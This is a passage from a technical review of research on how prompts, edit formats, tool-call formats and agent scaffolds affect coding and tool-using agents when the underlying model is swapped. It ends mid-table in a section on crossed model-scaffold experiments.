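For each new task, GPT-5 rewrites the source prompt according to the summary, so the target model does not have to attempt the task first. Each later adaptation therefore takes little compute, but the initial search can require much more. With 20 rounds, 20 questions and 10 rewrites per question, it allows up to 4,000 rewrites for each task and model, though questions the model already solves need none.

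On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, PromptBridge raised o3's score from 48.61% to 56.36%. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the prompt knowing only the target model's name. That rewrite lowered o3's score to 31.88%, so the summary seems to matter on harder problems. It mattered much less for Llama-3.1-70B on HumanEval, where the plain rewrite scored 78.66% and PromptBridge scored 79.88%, slightly above the 79.47% from Llama's supposedly optimal prompt.

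It is unclear how much of the improvement is specific to each target model. The adapted prompt for o3 includes instructions to use exact function names, return code without commentary, and handle empty inputs and other edge cases carefully. Most coding models, including GPT-4o, would probably benefit from those instructions.

### Results in agent scaffolds

The researchers then tested PromptBridge on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems in real software repositories for an agent to fix. They used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, with o4-mini as the source model.

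| Model | Default prompt | Prompt tuned for o4-mini | Prompt adapted by PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 38.60% | 42.20% | Not applicable |
| o3 | 32.00% | 33.40% | 46.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.60% | 7.60% | 8.80% |

The abstract reports a 27.39% relative improvement for o3, which appears to be miscalculated. The paper's formula divides the gain by the score before adaptation, which gives (46.00 − 33.40) / 33.40, or 37.7%. Dividing by the score after adaptation, 46.00, gives the published number. In absolute terms, o3 gained 12.6 points, or 63 more tasks. Llama's 15.79% relative gain is 1.2 points, or 6 tasks, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's relative gain was only 2.5%.

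The gains on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks, are also relative. With GPT-4o as the source model, they were 39.44% for o3 and 10.53% for o4-mini. GPT-4o itself solved 12 tasks (15%) with the default prompt and 15 (18.75%) after tuning. In a second test, with o3 as the source, PromptBridge improved GPT-4o's score by 25% over the default prompt, which is only 3 more tasks if GPT-4o again started from 15%.

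Adapting the prompts helped less in MapCoder, a scaffold in which four model-driven agents recall similar problems, plan, write code and debug it. With GPT-4o in all four roles, MapCoder solved 92.68% of HumanEval. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced GPT-4o in every role, the score fell to 87.59% with the old prompts and 87.80% with adapted ones. When Llama took over only the planning role, adapting the prompt lowered the score from 92.07% to 87.20%. Without MapCoder, Llama solved only 68.70% of the same problems when it answered once with GPT-4o's prompt. The scaffold's planning and debugging steps may correct many of the mistakes that a poorly matched prompt would cause.

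### Milder results from chess and shortened prompts

Other experiments suggest that tuned prompts travel fairly well. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, used six automatic methods to tune prompts for eight models on chess puzzles. Every model started from the same sentence, which asked it to find the single best move. The researchers then took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it to the other seven. (The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed no prompt because its best one was the original sentence.)

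Of these 49 transfers, 31 raised the target's average score on 559 test puzzles, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. The results depended heavily on the pair. A prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a model that chooses among listed moves instead of generating text, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%, above the 16.28% average from the best method applied to DeepSeek itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had gained the most from its own tuning, about 7.6 points with the best method, but its prompt hurt five of the seven others. A large gain on the source model therefore doesn't guarantee that a prompt will help other models, and may sometimes come from fitting the source model closely.

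Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a prompt for individual models, then gave each shortened version to the five other models in the study. The original prompt was a 1,749-character worked example that showed a model how to turn programming requests into logical expressions. Their software removed pieces of it for as long as the model's output on two test requests stayed the same, cutting 65.3% of the characters on average.

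With random sampling turned off, 22 of the 30 transfers gave output in a valid form, and those 22 reproduced an average of 78.1% of the expected content. With some randomness, 28 of the 30 gave valid output, with an average of 75.1%. If the failed transfers are included and counted as zero, the averages fall to about 57% and 70%.

Very short prompts transferred worst. One that the software had cut to about 63 tokens for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the other models, while a version of about 97 tokens for the same model worked on all of them, with 93.4% average fidelity. The study covers one narrow task, but the risk seems plausible for agents generally. Developers who trim a prompt to save money may delete instructions that the current model doesn't need but its replacement does.

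### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Wang and colleagues compare a transferred prompt with the target's own best prompt, while Lesort and colleagues compare it with an untuned sentence. If p_0 is the untuned prompt, the two measurements are related by

A(t, p_s) − A(t, p_0) = [A(t, p_t) − A(t, p_0)] + gap(s → t)

The left side is how much the transferred prompt improves on no tuning. The term in brackets is how much the target would gain from its own tuning. A transferred prompt can therefore help the target and still leave a large transfer gap.

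On SWE-bench with o3, the prompt tuned for o4-mini scored 1.4 points above the default, which would count as a successful transfer under the chess baseline. But it scored 12.6 points below the adapted prompt, a serious loss by PromptBridge's measure. In the equation, 1.4 = 14.0 − 12.6, where 14.0 is the adapted prompt's gain over the default.

The loss from transferring a prompt also depends on how much tuning improves on the baseline. In the chess study, the best tuning method raised the average score by about two points or less for every model except Flash Lite. If the target's own best prompt is barely better than the starting sentence, a prompt from another model can't fall far behind it without scoring worse than the starting sentence. The coding models in PromptBridge often gained much more from tuning.

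After a model swap, the chess comparison helps developers decide whether to keep the old prompt or go back to a simple one. PromptBridge's comparison is more useful for deciding whether to spend time retuning. Alfageeh and colleagues instead measure how closely a shortened prompt reproduces the output of the full one.

### Which parts of a prompt carry over

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a working system at Amazon that extracts product details, such as a laptop's screen size, from catalogue entries. The paper divides the system's prompt into the task instructions, the structure of the required output (including the JSON schema and the rules for missing values), and the conventions of a particular model or vendor (including the system role and the chat template).

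They report that task instructions carry over reliably, while the schema and vendor-specific parts need adapting. Their software keeps the task instructions fixed and searches for better versions of the other two parts. It rejects any candidate whose output fails to parse, violates the schema or breaks a policy, and it penalises prompts whose output varies too much between samples. Most runs settled within 8 to 13 trials.

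The table covers only text input and compares a prompt reused word for word with one the software translated. F1 combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of correct details that the model finds. Each F1 score has a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

| Target model | F1, reused prompt | F1, translated prompt | Cost per call, reused to translated |
|---|---|---|---|
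| Nova Lite | 75.05% | 76.50% | 0.039 to 0.047 cents |
| Nova Pro | 74.84% | 76.28% | 0.52 to 0.62 cents |
| Nova Premier | 77.47% | 77.94% | 1.71 to 1.78 cents |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.70% | 78.26% | 5.1 to 16.2 cents |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.92% | 77.49% | 5.1 to 16.2 cents |

The gains are small, though larger for the weaker Nova models, and the researchers suggest that more capable models are less sensitive to these mismatches. For the Claude models, translation roughly tripled the cost of each call for a gain of about half a point, which many operators would not consider worthwhile. Experts who rewrote the prompt by hand did no better. Their text prompt for Nova Premier scored 77.38%, about the same as the reused one. The clearer benefit is in labour. Amazon's team estimates that the work takes about 60 person-days per model by hand and 2 with the software.

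The experiment gives only limited support to the finding about task instructions. The software never changed them, so the results can't show whether a new wording would have helped. The paper also says that reusing the other parts frequently leads to schema violations, but it gives no rates. Separating task instructions from the other parts still makes sense for agents, whose prompts usually contain a lot of output structure and vendor conventions as well as task instructions.

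*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible reason why prompts don't transfer perfectly. The researchers compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions, deleting sentences from the prompts one at a time to see how much each deletion changed the models' confidence. Across pairs of models, the median r² (the share of variation in one model's results explained by the other's) was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. Two models can therefore agree on an answer while depending on different parts of the prompt. The gap between these figures narrowed when the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it reversed for questions that both models answered correctly, so this difference in what models depend on explains at most part of the problem.

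### Wording and the decision to call a tool

Wording can also affect whether an agent's model uses a tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six open-weight models questions about molecules, graphs, music, tables and mathematics, along with tools that could help answer them. They asked each question in five wordings, none of which mentioned the tools. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count certain atoms in a molecule. It called the counting tool and answered correctly under four wordings. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the wrong answer.

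If c is the share of jobs in which the model calls a tool, then

accuracy = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

where a₁ is its accuracy in jobs with a call and a₀ its accuracy in jobs without one. For example, suppose a model is right 98% of the time with the tool and 45% without it. If a swap reduces its calls from 95% of jobs to 60%, accuracy falls from about 95% to 77%, although the new model is just as good at using the tool.

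One cause was an instruction to give only the answer. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of molecule questions under that wording and in at least 61% under each of the others. On the graph questions, removing the instruction about output cut the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's call rate across wordings from 69 percentage points to 9. The same change made little difference for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. The six models barely agreed on which wordings led to more calls, so developers can't solve the problem by avoiding one phrase. An instruction to answer briefly might work well with the source model but stop the target model from calling tools.

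The vendor's own tool-calling format helped in some cases. On molecules, the three models tested with it called the tool every time under all five wordings. The benefit was smaller on graphs. On tables, where the tools returned only intermediate values, Mistral-Small-24B's call rate still ranged from 28% to 90%. The study used paraphrased prompts that nobody had tuned for a source model, so it shows one way a swap can cause harm but doesn't measure a transfer gap.

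### Moving an agent's stored state

An agent that has run for some time also has stored files containing a description of its role, standing rules and notes from earlier work. Operators usually load these files onto the new model and expect the agent to behave as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, using three open-weight models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

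The stored state described a careful office assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and included three memories of refusing to cut corners. The researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a workplace decision from one of 12 regulated fields and challenged its choice. Another model judged whether the agent had followed the rules. To measure ordinary variation, they repeated the test with the same model in a fresh session. They also ran each model without the role description and memories.

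Across 5,760 runs, some model swaps shifted compliance significantly and others did not, even though the stored files were identical. All the models promised to comply, so asking a new model whether it would follow the rules could not detect the difference. The stored files greatly improved one model's compliance but had a negligible effect on the other two. An operator who had tested the files on the first model might therefore wrongly expect them to produce the same good behaviour on its replacement.

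The researchers wrote the memories themselves, whereas a working agent's notes usually come from the old model and may suit its habits, so the experiment leaves out a likely source of trouble. Kang and colleagues cite a test by Goyal and Ray that comes closer to this case. Records with fixed fields moved reliably between models, but with compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points depending on the direction of the move. This suggests that an agent expected to change models should keep important facts in fixed fields, though it is one experiment with a single swap.

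### Limits for long agent runs

A single-prompt test can miss losses that matter over a long job. Suppose a job has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, and swapping the model lowers the chance of success per step from 99.5% to 99%. The chance of finishing then falls from about 61% to 37%. On HumanEval, the same half-point difference is less than one problem, so the test would probably not detect it. This calculation is too pessimistic for many jobs because real agents can notice and correct some errors, as the MapCoder results suggest, but a single-prompt test can't measure that recovery either.

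Prompts that help with isolated decisions may also do little for a sequence of them. Lesort and colleagues had three of their models play up to ten moves against the chess program Stockfish, with and without the prompts that had improved their puzzle scores. Flash Lite's average loss per move, as judged by Stockfish, fell from 56.0 to 52.7 hundredths of a pawn. None of the three models' changes was statistically significant. Each move was a separate request containing only the current position, so unlike most agents, the models did not have to handle a growing history.

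Stopping is another behaviour that appears only in a loop. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced their tools with ones that always returned "no information", four models kept calling them until they reached the call limit on 17% to 68% of the table questions. A prompt tuned on a model that gives up sensibly may lack instructions on when to stop, and a test with one reply per question would not reveal this.

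PromptBridge's SWE-bench result is the best evidence here that lessons from short tasks can help a longer-running agent, since its mapping came entirely from single-answer coding problems. But only one model, o3, gained much, and a final score doesn't show whether the agent made fewer mistakes or recovered from more of them. These experiments also swap the model before each job starts, not partway through.

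## Experiments on tool formats and on training within one scaffold

A scaffold also fixes the format in which the model must write its actions. This matters a lot for coding agents, because nearly every job ends in a change to a file and scaffolds differ in how the model must write it. Some researchers have varied only this format while keeping the model and tasks the same. A few of the resulting differences are much larger than those from transferred prompts.

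### Four ways to write one edit

Suppose a three-line function should add a delivery charge of 5 but subtracts it. An agent could write the fix in any of these edit formats (the tags in the last one are invented):

```
Patch (unified diff)
@@ -1,3 +1,3 @@
 function total(price) {
-  return price - 5;
+  return price + 5;
 }

String replacement
old text:   return price - 5;
new text:   return price + 5;

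Whole file
function total(price) {
  return price + 5;
}

Line tags
the model reads:    1:a3|function total(price) {
                    2:f1|  return price - 5;
                    3:0e|}
the model writes:   replace line 2:f1 with   return price + 5;
```

A patch lists the removed and added lines, with some unchanged lines around them so that software can find the right place. In a standard unified diff, the header also gives line numbers and line counts, which the model has to write before the lines themselves. Codex uses OpenAI's own patch format, which has different rules.

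Claude Code uses string replacement. The format is simple, but the model has to copy the old text exactly, including spaces, and the text must occur only once in the file. Rewriting the whole file avoids matching, but it is slow and expensive for long files, and the model may change other lines by accident.

With line tags, the scaffold labels each line the model reads with a short hash, a value computed from the line's content. To edit a line, the model gives its tag instead of copying the text. If the file has changed since the model read it, the tag will probably no longer match, and the scaffold will reject the edit.

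### Bölük's test of three edit tools

In February 2026, the security researcher Can Bölük compared patches, string replacement and his own line-tag format, "hashline", on 16 models (Bölük 2026, *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*). He took files from the React codebase and introduced small bugs, such as a swapped operator or a missing early return. Each agent received a plain description of the bug and tools for reading, editing and writing files. Bölük then compared the agent's file with the original. He ran each of the 180 tasks three times.

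Patches were the worst format for nearly every model. Bölük reports patch failure rates of 50.7% for xAI's Grok 4 and 46.2% for GLM-4.7. Grok Code Fast 1, a smaller xAI model, solved 6.7% of tasks with patches and 68.3% with a different edit tool. An operator who put this model into a scaffold that accepts only patches might reasonably conclude that it can't program.

Failed edits also cost money even when the agent eventually succeeds. With the better format, Grok 4 Fast produced 61% fewer output tokens because it no longer made repeated attempts.

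The evidence for line tags is weaker than the evidence against patches. Bölük built the winning format and maintains the scaffold he tested it in, though he has published the code and the results of each run. He reports that hashline matched or beat string replacement for most models, a much weaker result than the one for Grok Code Fast 1. His article doesn't give that model's score with string replacement, so most of its gain may have come from dropping patches.

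The tasks also make the edit format look more important than it usually is. Each task description identifies the faulty function and roughly what is wrong with it, so most of the work is writing the edit. On harder tasks, an agent can fail for many other reasons, so a better edit tool would probably raise the score less.

### Diff-XYZ

Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues at the software company JetBrains isolated the edit format more strictly in *Diff-XYZ* (2025). They collected 1,000 real edits in five programming languages, each with the old code, the new code and the difference between them. They gave a model two of the three and asked for the third. There is no agent loop, so the model cannot read an error and try again.

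The task closest to an agent's work is writing the edit from the old and new code. The researchers described each format in the prompt, gave one example, and applied the model's edit to the old file. The table shows how often the result matched the intended file exactly, ignoring blank lines. "Relaxed header" means a unified diff without line numbers, and "word markers" means one that labels lines with ADD, DEL and CON instead of plus signs, minus signs and spaces.

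| Model | Unified diff | Relaxed header | Word markers | Search-replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 30% | 1% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 8% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 69% | 1% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 44% | 0% | 7% |

Search-replace, a form of string replacement, was the best format for the three larger models but nearly useless for GPT-4.1 nano. If a team moved from GPT-4.1 to nano to save money, its score on this task would drop from 95% to 7% with search-replace, but only from 81% to 50% with unified diffs, so a team using search-replace would do better to switch formats when it switched models.

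Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search-replace helps because each replacement is self-contained, whereas a diff has line numbers and lengths that must agree with each other. This can't be the whole explanation, since removing the line numbers made every model in the table worse. Models also scored close to zero with the word markers, which are arguably easier for a person to read. Familiarity may matter more than clarity, since models have presumably seen many ordinary diffs in training and very few with these markers.

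Older results point the other way. Aider, an open-source coding agent, scored higher on its benchmark when unified diffs replaced a search-replace format. Bölük cites Aider's figures for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 26% in one format and 59% in another. GPT-3.5 scored only 19% in the format that suited GPT-4 Turbo because it often wrote invalid diffs. A developer who chose a format to suit one generation of models could have had the wrong format for the next.

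### From failed edits to failed runs

A scaffold often gives up after several failures in a row, so a poor edit format can end a job early. Suppose each attempt at an edit fails with probability p = 0.507, independently of earlier attempts, and the scaffold stops the run after four consecutive failures. For a job that needs ten edits:

chance that one edit ends the run = p⁴ = 0.507⁴ ≈ 6.6%

chance that the run ends early = 1 − (1 − 0.066)¹⁰ ≈ 50%

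average attempts per edit = (1 − p⁴) / (1 − p) ≈ 1.9

About half of all runs would end early, and the others would need nearly twice as many edit calls as necessary. With a better format that had a 25% failure rate, the scaffold would stop only about 4% of runs, and with a 10% failure rate, about 0.1%.

The example treats 50.7% as the share of individual edit calls that fail, but Bölük doesn't define the figure. It probably isn't the share of runs that fail, because GLM-4.7's rate of 46.2% doesn't match any whole number of failures in the 540 runs per model (249 would be 46.1% and 250 would be 46.3%). Edit calls are the most likely alternative. If he did count edit calls, the average includes repeated attempts at hard edits, so it may not be the chance that a first attempt fails.

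The assumption that errors are independent is the weaker one, because a model that misunderstands a tool tends to make the same mistake again. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined runs in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold that stops an agent after repeated identical failures. It stopped 55 runs in their experiments, and in 48 of them Moonshot's Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit call without its required content. Only one of the roughly 48 affected runs scored above zero.

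In one of these jobs, Kimi had finished its design but sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. If each failed attempt raised the next attempt's chance of failing to 90%, the chance of an edit failing four times in a row would rise from 6.6% to 37%, and about 99% of ten-edit runs would end early.

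Agents can also do better than the simple calculation implies, since a model that can't write patches may be able to rewrite the whole file instead. Bölük's agents had a tool for writing files, so they could apparently have done this. Grok Code Fast 1's score of 6.7% suggests that rewriting files seldom helped that model.

### Formats for other tool calls

Outside code editing, models usually write tool calls in JSON, but a scaffold can use another format. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON with programmatic calls, in which the model writes a short Python script that calls the tools as functions. The study tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models on 309 problems from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether models choose the right function and arguments.

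Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra gained the most, with Sol rising from 72.2% to 82.8%. But GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. In scripts of more than one line, all three wrote a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break, so Python rejected the script.

A swap between two of these models shows how much the format can matter:

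| Call format | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Change after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 71.5% | 79.3% | +7.8 points |
| Python script | 76.1% | 55.0% | −21.1 points |

The same model swap looks like an upgrade in one scaffold and a serious regression in the other. Each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the fall is well beyond chance, but the rise might be due to chance.

GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025, don't have the fault, but GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, does. This doesn't fit well with Patel and colleagues' description of the fault as one that newer generations no longer have. A team can't assume that a model with a later version number won't have the fault. The test ended after one script, so a real agent that saw Python's error message might have recovered with an extra step.

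In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) removed programming notation from tool calls. The model thinks about the request, then writes the name of every available tool followed by YES or NO. A simple program reads the list and runs the chosen tools, and a separate step writes the reply. Across ten models and 6,400 trials, the share of correct tool choices rose from 69.1% with the models' built-in tool calling to 87.5% with this method.

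The gains varied widely. GPT-5 improved from 85.9% to 92.2%, DeepSeek V3 from 78.4% to 94.7%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 by more than 50 points. The open-weight models gained 26.1 points on average, compared with 10.6 for the closed models.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from the format. The new method also makes the model consider each tool in turn and doesn't require it to write a reply at the same time, and either change could help on its own. The researchers accessed all the open-weight models through one host, Together AI. Faults in the template and parser once caused vLLM to lose most of Kimi K2's tool calls, so some of Kimi's improvement may come from bypassing the host's tool-calling software. The tools took no arguments, so the method would have to be extended before it could replace JSON in most agents.

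Models with more ability to spare seem to tolerate strict formats better. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems and asked them to reason either freely or in a detailed JSON structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both ways. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also scored about 89% when it reasoned freely but only 52.5% in JSON. With equally detailed instructions that allowed ordinary prose, Haiku scored 80.7%, so prompt length explains only a small part of the loss.

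Much of Haiku's loss came from reaching its output limit before it gave an answer, which an operator could fix by raising the limit. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when the limit was not an obstacle. It did worst when it had to submit its answer through a tool call, where its score fell from 60% to 10% because it wrote the arguments without working through the problem first. Letting the models reason before they filled in the JSON recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini.

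These were mathematics questions, and most formats do little harm on easy ones. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of output format in 43 of 48 cases. Still, a team that replaces Sonnet with Haiku after comparing them on free-form answers would have no warning of a 36-point loss. The risk is probably highest when a cheaper model takes over hard tasks in a scaffold that doesn't let it reason before a call.

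### Where the preferences come from

Training explains at least some of these preferences. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to write patches in V4A, a format OpenAI created. When Glukhov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a diff without describing the format, it frequently wrote V4A, and only 43% of its answers parsed as unified diffs. When the prompt described the format, 99% parsed, and the share of exactly correct edits rose from 34% to 76%.

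A short description can therefore override a trained habit, but it can also make a model worse at other tasks. The same description lowered GPT-4.1's score on the opposite task, reading a diff and writing out the new file, from 92% to 81%, apparently because the model sometimes wrote a diff instead of code. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 70% to 5%. An agent often has to do both tasks, so a team that adds format instructions after a swap should test other steps as well as the one it meant to fix.

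Habits can also form when developers train a model inside a working scaffold. They commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives attempt i an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that task. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In its basic form, GRPO applies this number to everything the model wrote during the attempt. A successful run thus reinforces the model's way of writing tool calls in that scaffold along with its way of solving the problem.

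### Training one model in four scaffolds

Coding scaffolds such as Codex and Claude Code are hard to use for training because developers would normally have to rebuild them inside the training software. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by placing a proxy between the scaffold and the model's server. The scaffold sends its requests as usual. The proxy translates each request for the server, records the exact tokens the model generates and their probabilities, and returns the reply in the format the scaffold uses. When the job ends, the system runs tests on the changed code and uses the result as the score.

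The team trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, separately in four unmodified scaffolds and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen Code is the native scaffold for this model family, and Pi is a small open-source coding agent.

| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 points |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 points |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 points |
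| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 points |

The scores before training are the most relevant to a model swap. The same weights solved 34.6% of the problems in Qwen Code and 3.8% in Codex. Xu and colleagues think the cause is Codex's unfamiliar tools, its handling of context and its way of submitting patches, though they didn't test these separately. Training closed most of the gap, so the model already had much of the necessary ability. But the version trained in Codex still scored lower than the untrained model did in any of the other three scaffolds.

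Familiarity with a vendor's own scaffold can't fully explain the results, because the untrained model did almost as well in Pi as in Qwen Code. Pi offers only four basic tools, for reading, writing and editing files and running commands, and perhaps any coding model can use these.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern with a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Training raised the model's score from 57.2% to 66.6% in the OpenCode scaffold, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code, and from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands. The lowest starting score again rose the most, and the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8. Larger models may work better in unfamiliar scaffolds, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

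Polar's results show that a model can learn to use an awkward scaffold. The team tested each trained version only in the scaffold where it had trained, so the results don't show whether this training makes the model worse in other scaffolds.

### What happens when the tools change after training

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing for that harm in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, to use tool calls to play ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a table.

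They built three scaffolds. The minimal one gave each tool a one-line description. The middle one also listed, at every step, which tools the agent could currently use. The rich one added full descriptions of when each tool works and how it combines with others, and reminded the agent what it was carrying. The researchers trained agents in each scaffold with one set of 13 tools. They then changed how the agent had to write its calls, although the possible actions stayed the same:

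```
Training        Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
Mild change     NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
Strong change   ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The mild change renamed the tools and their parameters, and even agents trained in the minimal scaffold adapted to it. The strong change also merged the 13 tools into 5. Under the strong change, the 7B model completed 2.7% of tasks after training with GRPO in the minimal scaffold, compared with 13.5% without any training.

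The researchers looked more closely at the 7B model trained with GiGPO, a method that also assigns credit to individual steps.

| Training scaffold | Points lost under the strong change | Calls in an invalid format |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 47.8 | 81.2% |
| Middle | 45.2 | 75.1% |
| Rich | 17.3 | 4.3% |

The failed calls often matched neither the old tools nor the new ones. For example, agents wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")` or `goto_dresser()`, which express the right intention but name nonexistent tools. Agents from the rich scaffold wrote almost every call correctly, but about a third of those valid calls were for actions that were impossible at that moment, so their performance also dropped.

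Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should train agents in an informative scaffold. The results support this for the original tools. A 7B model given the rich scaffold only after training scored 22.5 points lower than one trained in it from the start. For the 3B model, extra training with 20% of the original budget closed part of a similar gap.

The evidence on robustness to new tools is less clear, because agents trained in the rich scaffold also had its full descriptions during the test. Those descriptions also explained the new tools, so some of the advantage may come from better instructions at test time rather than from training. Testing an agent trained in the minimal scaffold on the new tools, with the rich descriptions, would help separate the two effects.

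On a simulated shopping site, one agent's success rate similarly fell from 54.7% to 33.5% after its tools changed. Both models are small and much older than current agent models, and the researchers limit their conclusions to models trained for narrow, fixed workflows. The experiment changed the tools and kept the same model, but a new model swapped into a scaffold can also face tools that differ from the ones it trained on.

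### How much dependence training creates

The claim that training in one scaffold causes dependence on it can mean either that the gains don't carry over to another scaffold or that the model becomes worse in other scaffolds than it was before training. Of the results here, only the GRPO result from ALFWorld clearly shows the second, more serious effect, and it involves a small model and a drastic change of tools.

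The milder version has better support. *CoTrace* (2026) describes agents for command-line work whose model and scaffold improved together. On the original set of tasks, two trained versions of the model solved 10 and 12 more tasks than the base model. On another benchmark of 89 tasks, run with an ordinary scaffold, the base model solved an average of 18.7 tasks, one trained version solved 18.3, and the other solved about one more than the base model. The tasks changed as well as the scaffold, so the lost gains can't all be attributed to the scaffold.

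Training in several scaffolds might fix this, but *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides little evidence either way. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on runs from four scaffolds and tested it in a fifth, where its score changed by −0.03 or +0.13 points, depending on how they calculated the advantages. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. However, the model had gained less than a point even in the four scaffolds it trained on, so there was little improvement to transfer. It solved only 2% to 9% of the problems, depending on the scaffold, and the researchers had no version trained in a single scaffold for comparison.

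It does show how strongly a scaffold shapes what a model does. Le and colleagues measured how often the model took actions such as searching, editing and running tests. The smallest difference between two scaffolds was at least 59 times the largest difference between the model before and after this training.

*Harness-S* (2026) is more encouraging. The method trains a model with several variants of one scaffold and uses successful runs in the variants to help it learn from tasks it failed in the original. Without further training, the model kept its advantage over models trained with other methods in Claude Code and in OpenClaw, another agent scaffold. It also beat a model trained with a fixed mixture of scaffolds. It still scored lower in Claude Code and OpenClaw than in the scaffold it was trained for.

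Training in one scaffold probably makes a model somewhat dependent on it, and training with a well-chosen variety of scaffolds seems to reduce this dependence without removing it. Developers of large models already use such variety. According to Le and colleagues, Moonshot varied the scaffold configuration while training Kimi K3, yet the model kept sending OpenHands the same malformed edit.

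## Experiments that run several models in several scaffolds

Swapping the model tests a scaffold's edit format, tool descriptions, time limits and stopping rules all at once. Experiments that vary one part at a time can't show how the parts' effects add up. Several research groups have therefore run complete agents, pairing each model with each scaffold on the same tasks (a crossed design). In some of these experiments, the choice of scaffold changes a model's score by a few points, and in others it determines whether the agent works at all.

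### What a crossed design measures

Suppose each model had a fixed strength, each scaffold had a fixed quality, and an agent's score simply added the two. A swap would then change the score by the same amount in every scaffold, and developers could predict the result from anyone's benchmark table. Real scores need another term:

A(m, h) = μ + a_m + b_h + i_mh

Here μ is the average score over the whole grid, a_m is how far model m lies above or below that average, and b_h is the same for scaffold h. The last term, i_mh, is the interaction: the points that this particular pairing scores beyond what its two parts predict. When target model t replaces source model s in scaffold h, the terms μ and b_h cancel:

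A(t, h) − A(s, h) = (a_t − a_s) + (i_th − i_sh)

The first bracket is the same in every scaffold. The second depends on the scaffold in which the model is swapped, so a leaderboard that used a different scaffold gives no information about it. If developers tuned the scaffold to the source model, i_sh is probably positive, and the agent loses that advantage when the model changes.

Most of these experiments compare different finished scaffolds, rather than one scaffold with a retuned version of itself. They therefore measure how models and scaffolds interact, and only approximate the transfer gap. They do resemble an operator's practical choice after a swap, which is to keep the current scaffold or install another.

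### Five models in four scaffolds

Li and colleagues tested five current models in four scaffolds that accept any model: OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen. Because openJiuwen is a framework for building agents, they assembled a coding agent from its standard parts. They ran all 20 pairings on three benchmarks, along with two native pairings, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for 66 configurations in all. They left prompts and tools close to their defaults and tuned nothing for a particular model, much like an operator who changes only the model's name.

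The largest differences appeared on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, where each task either passes or fails.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
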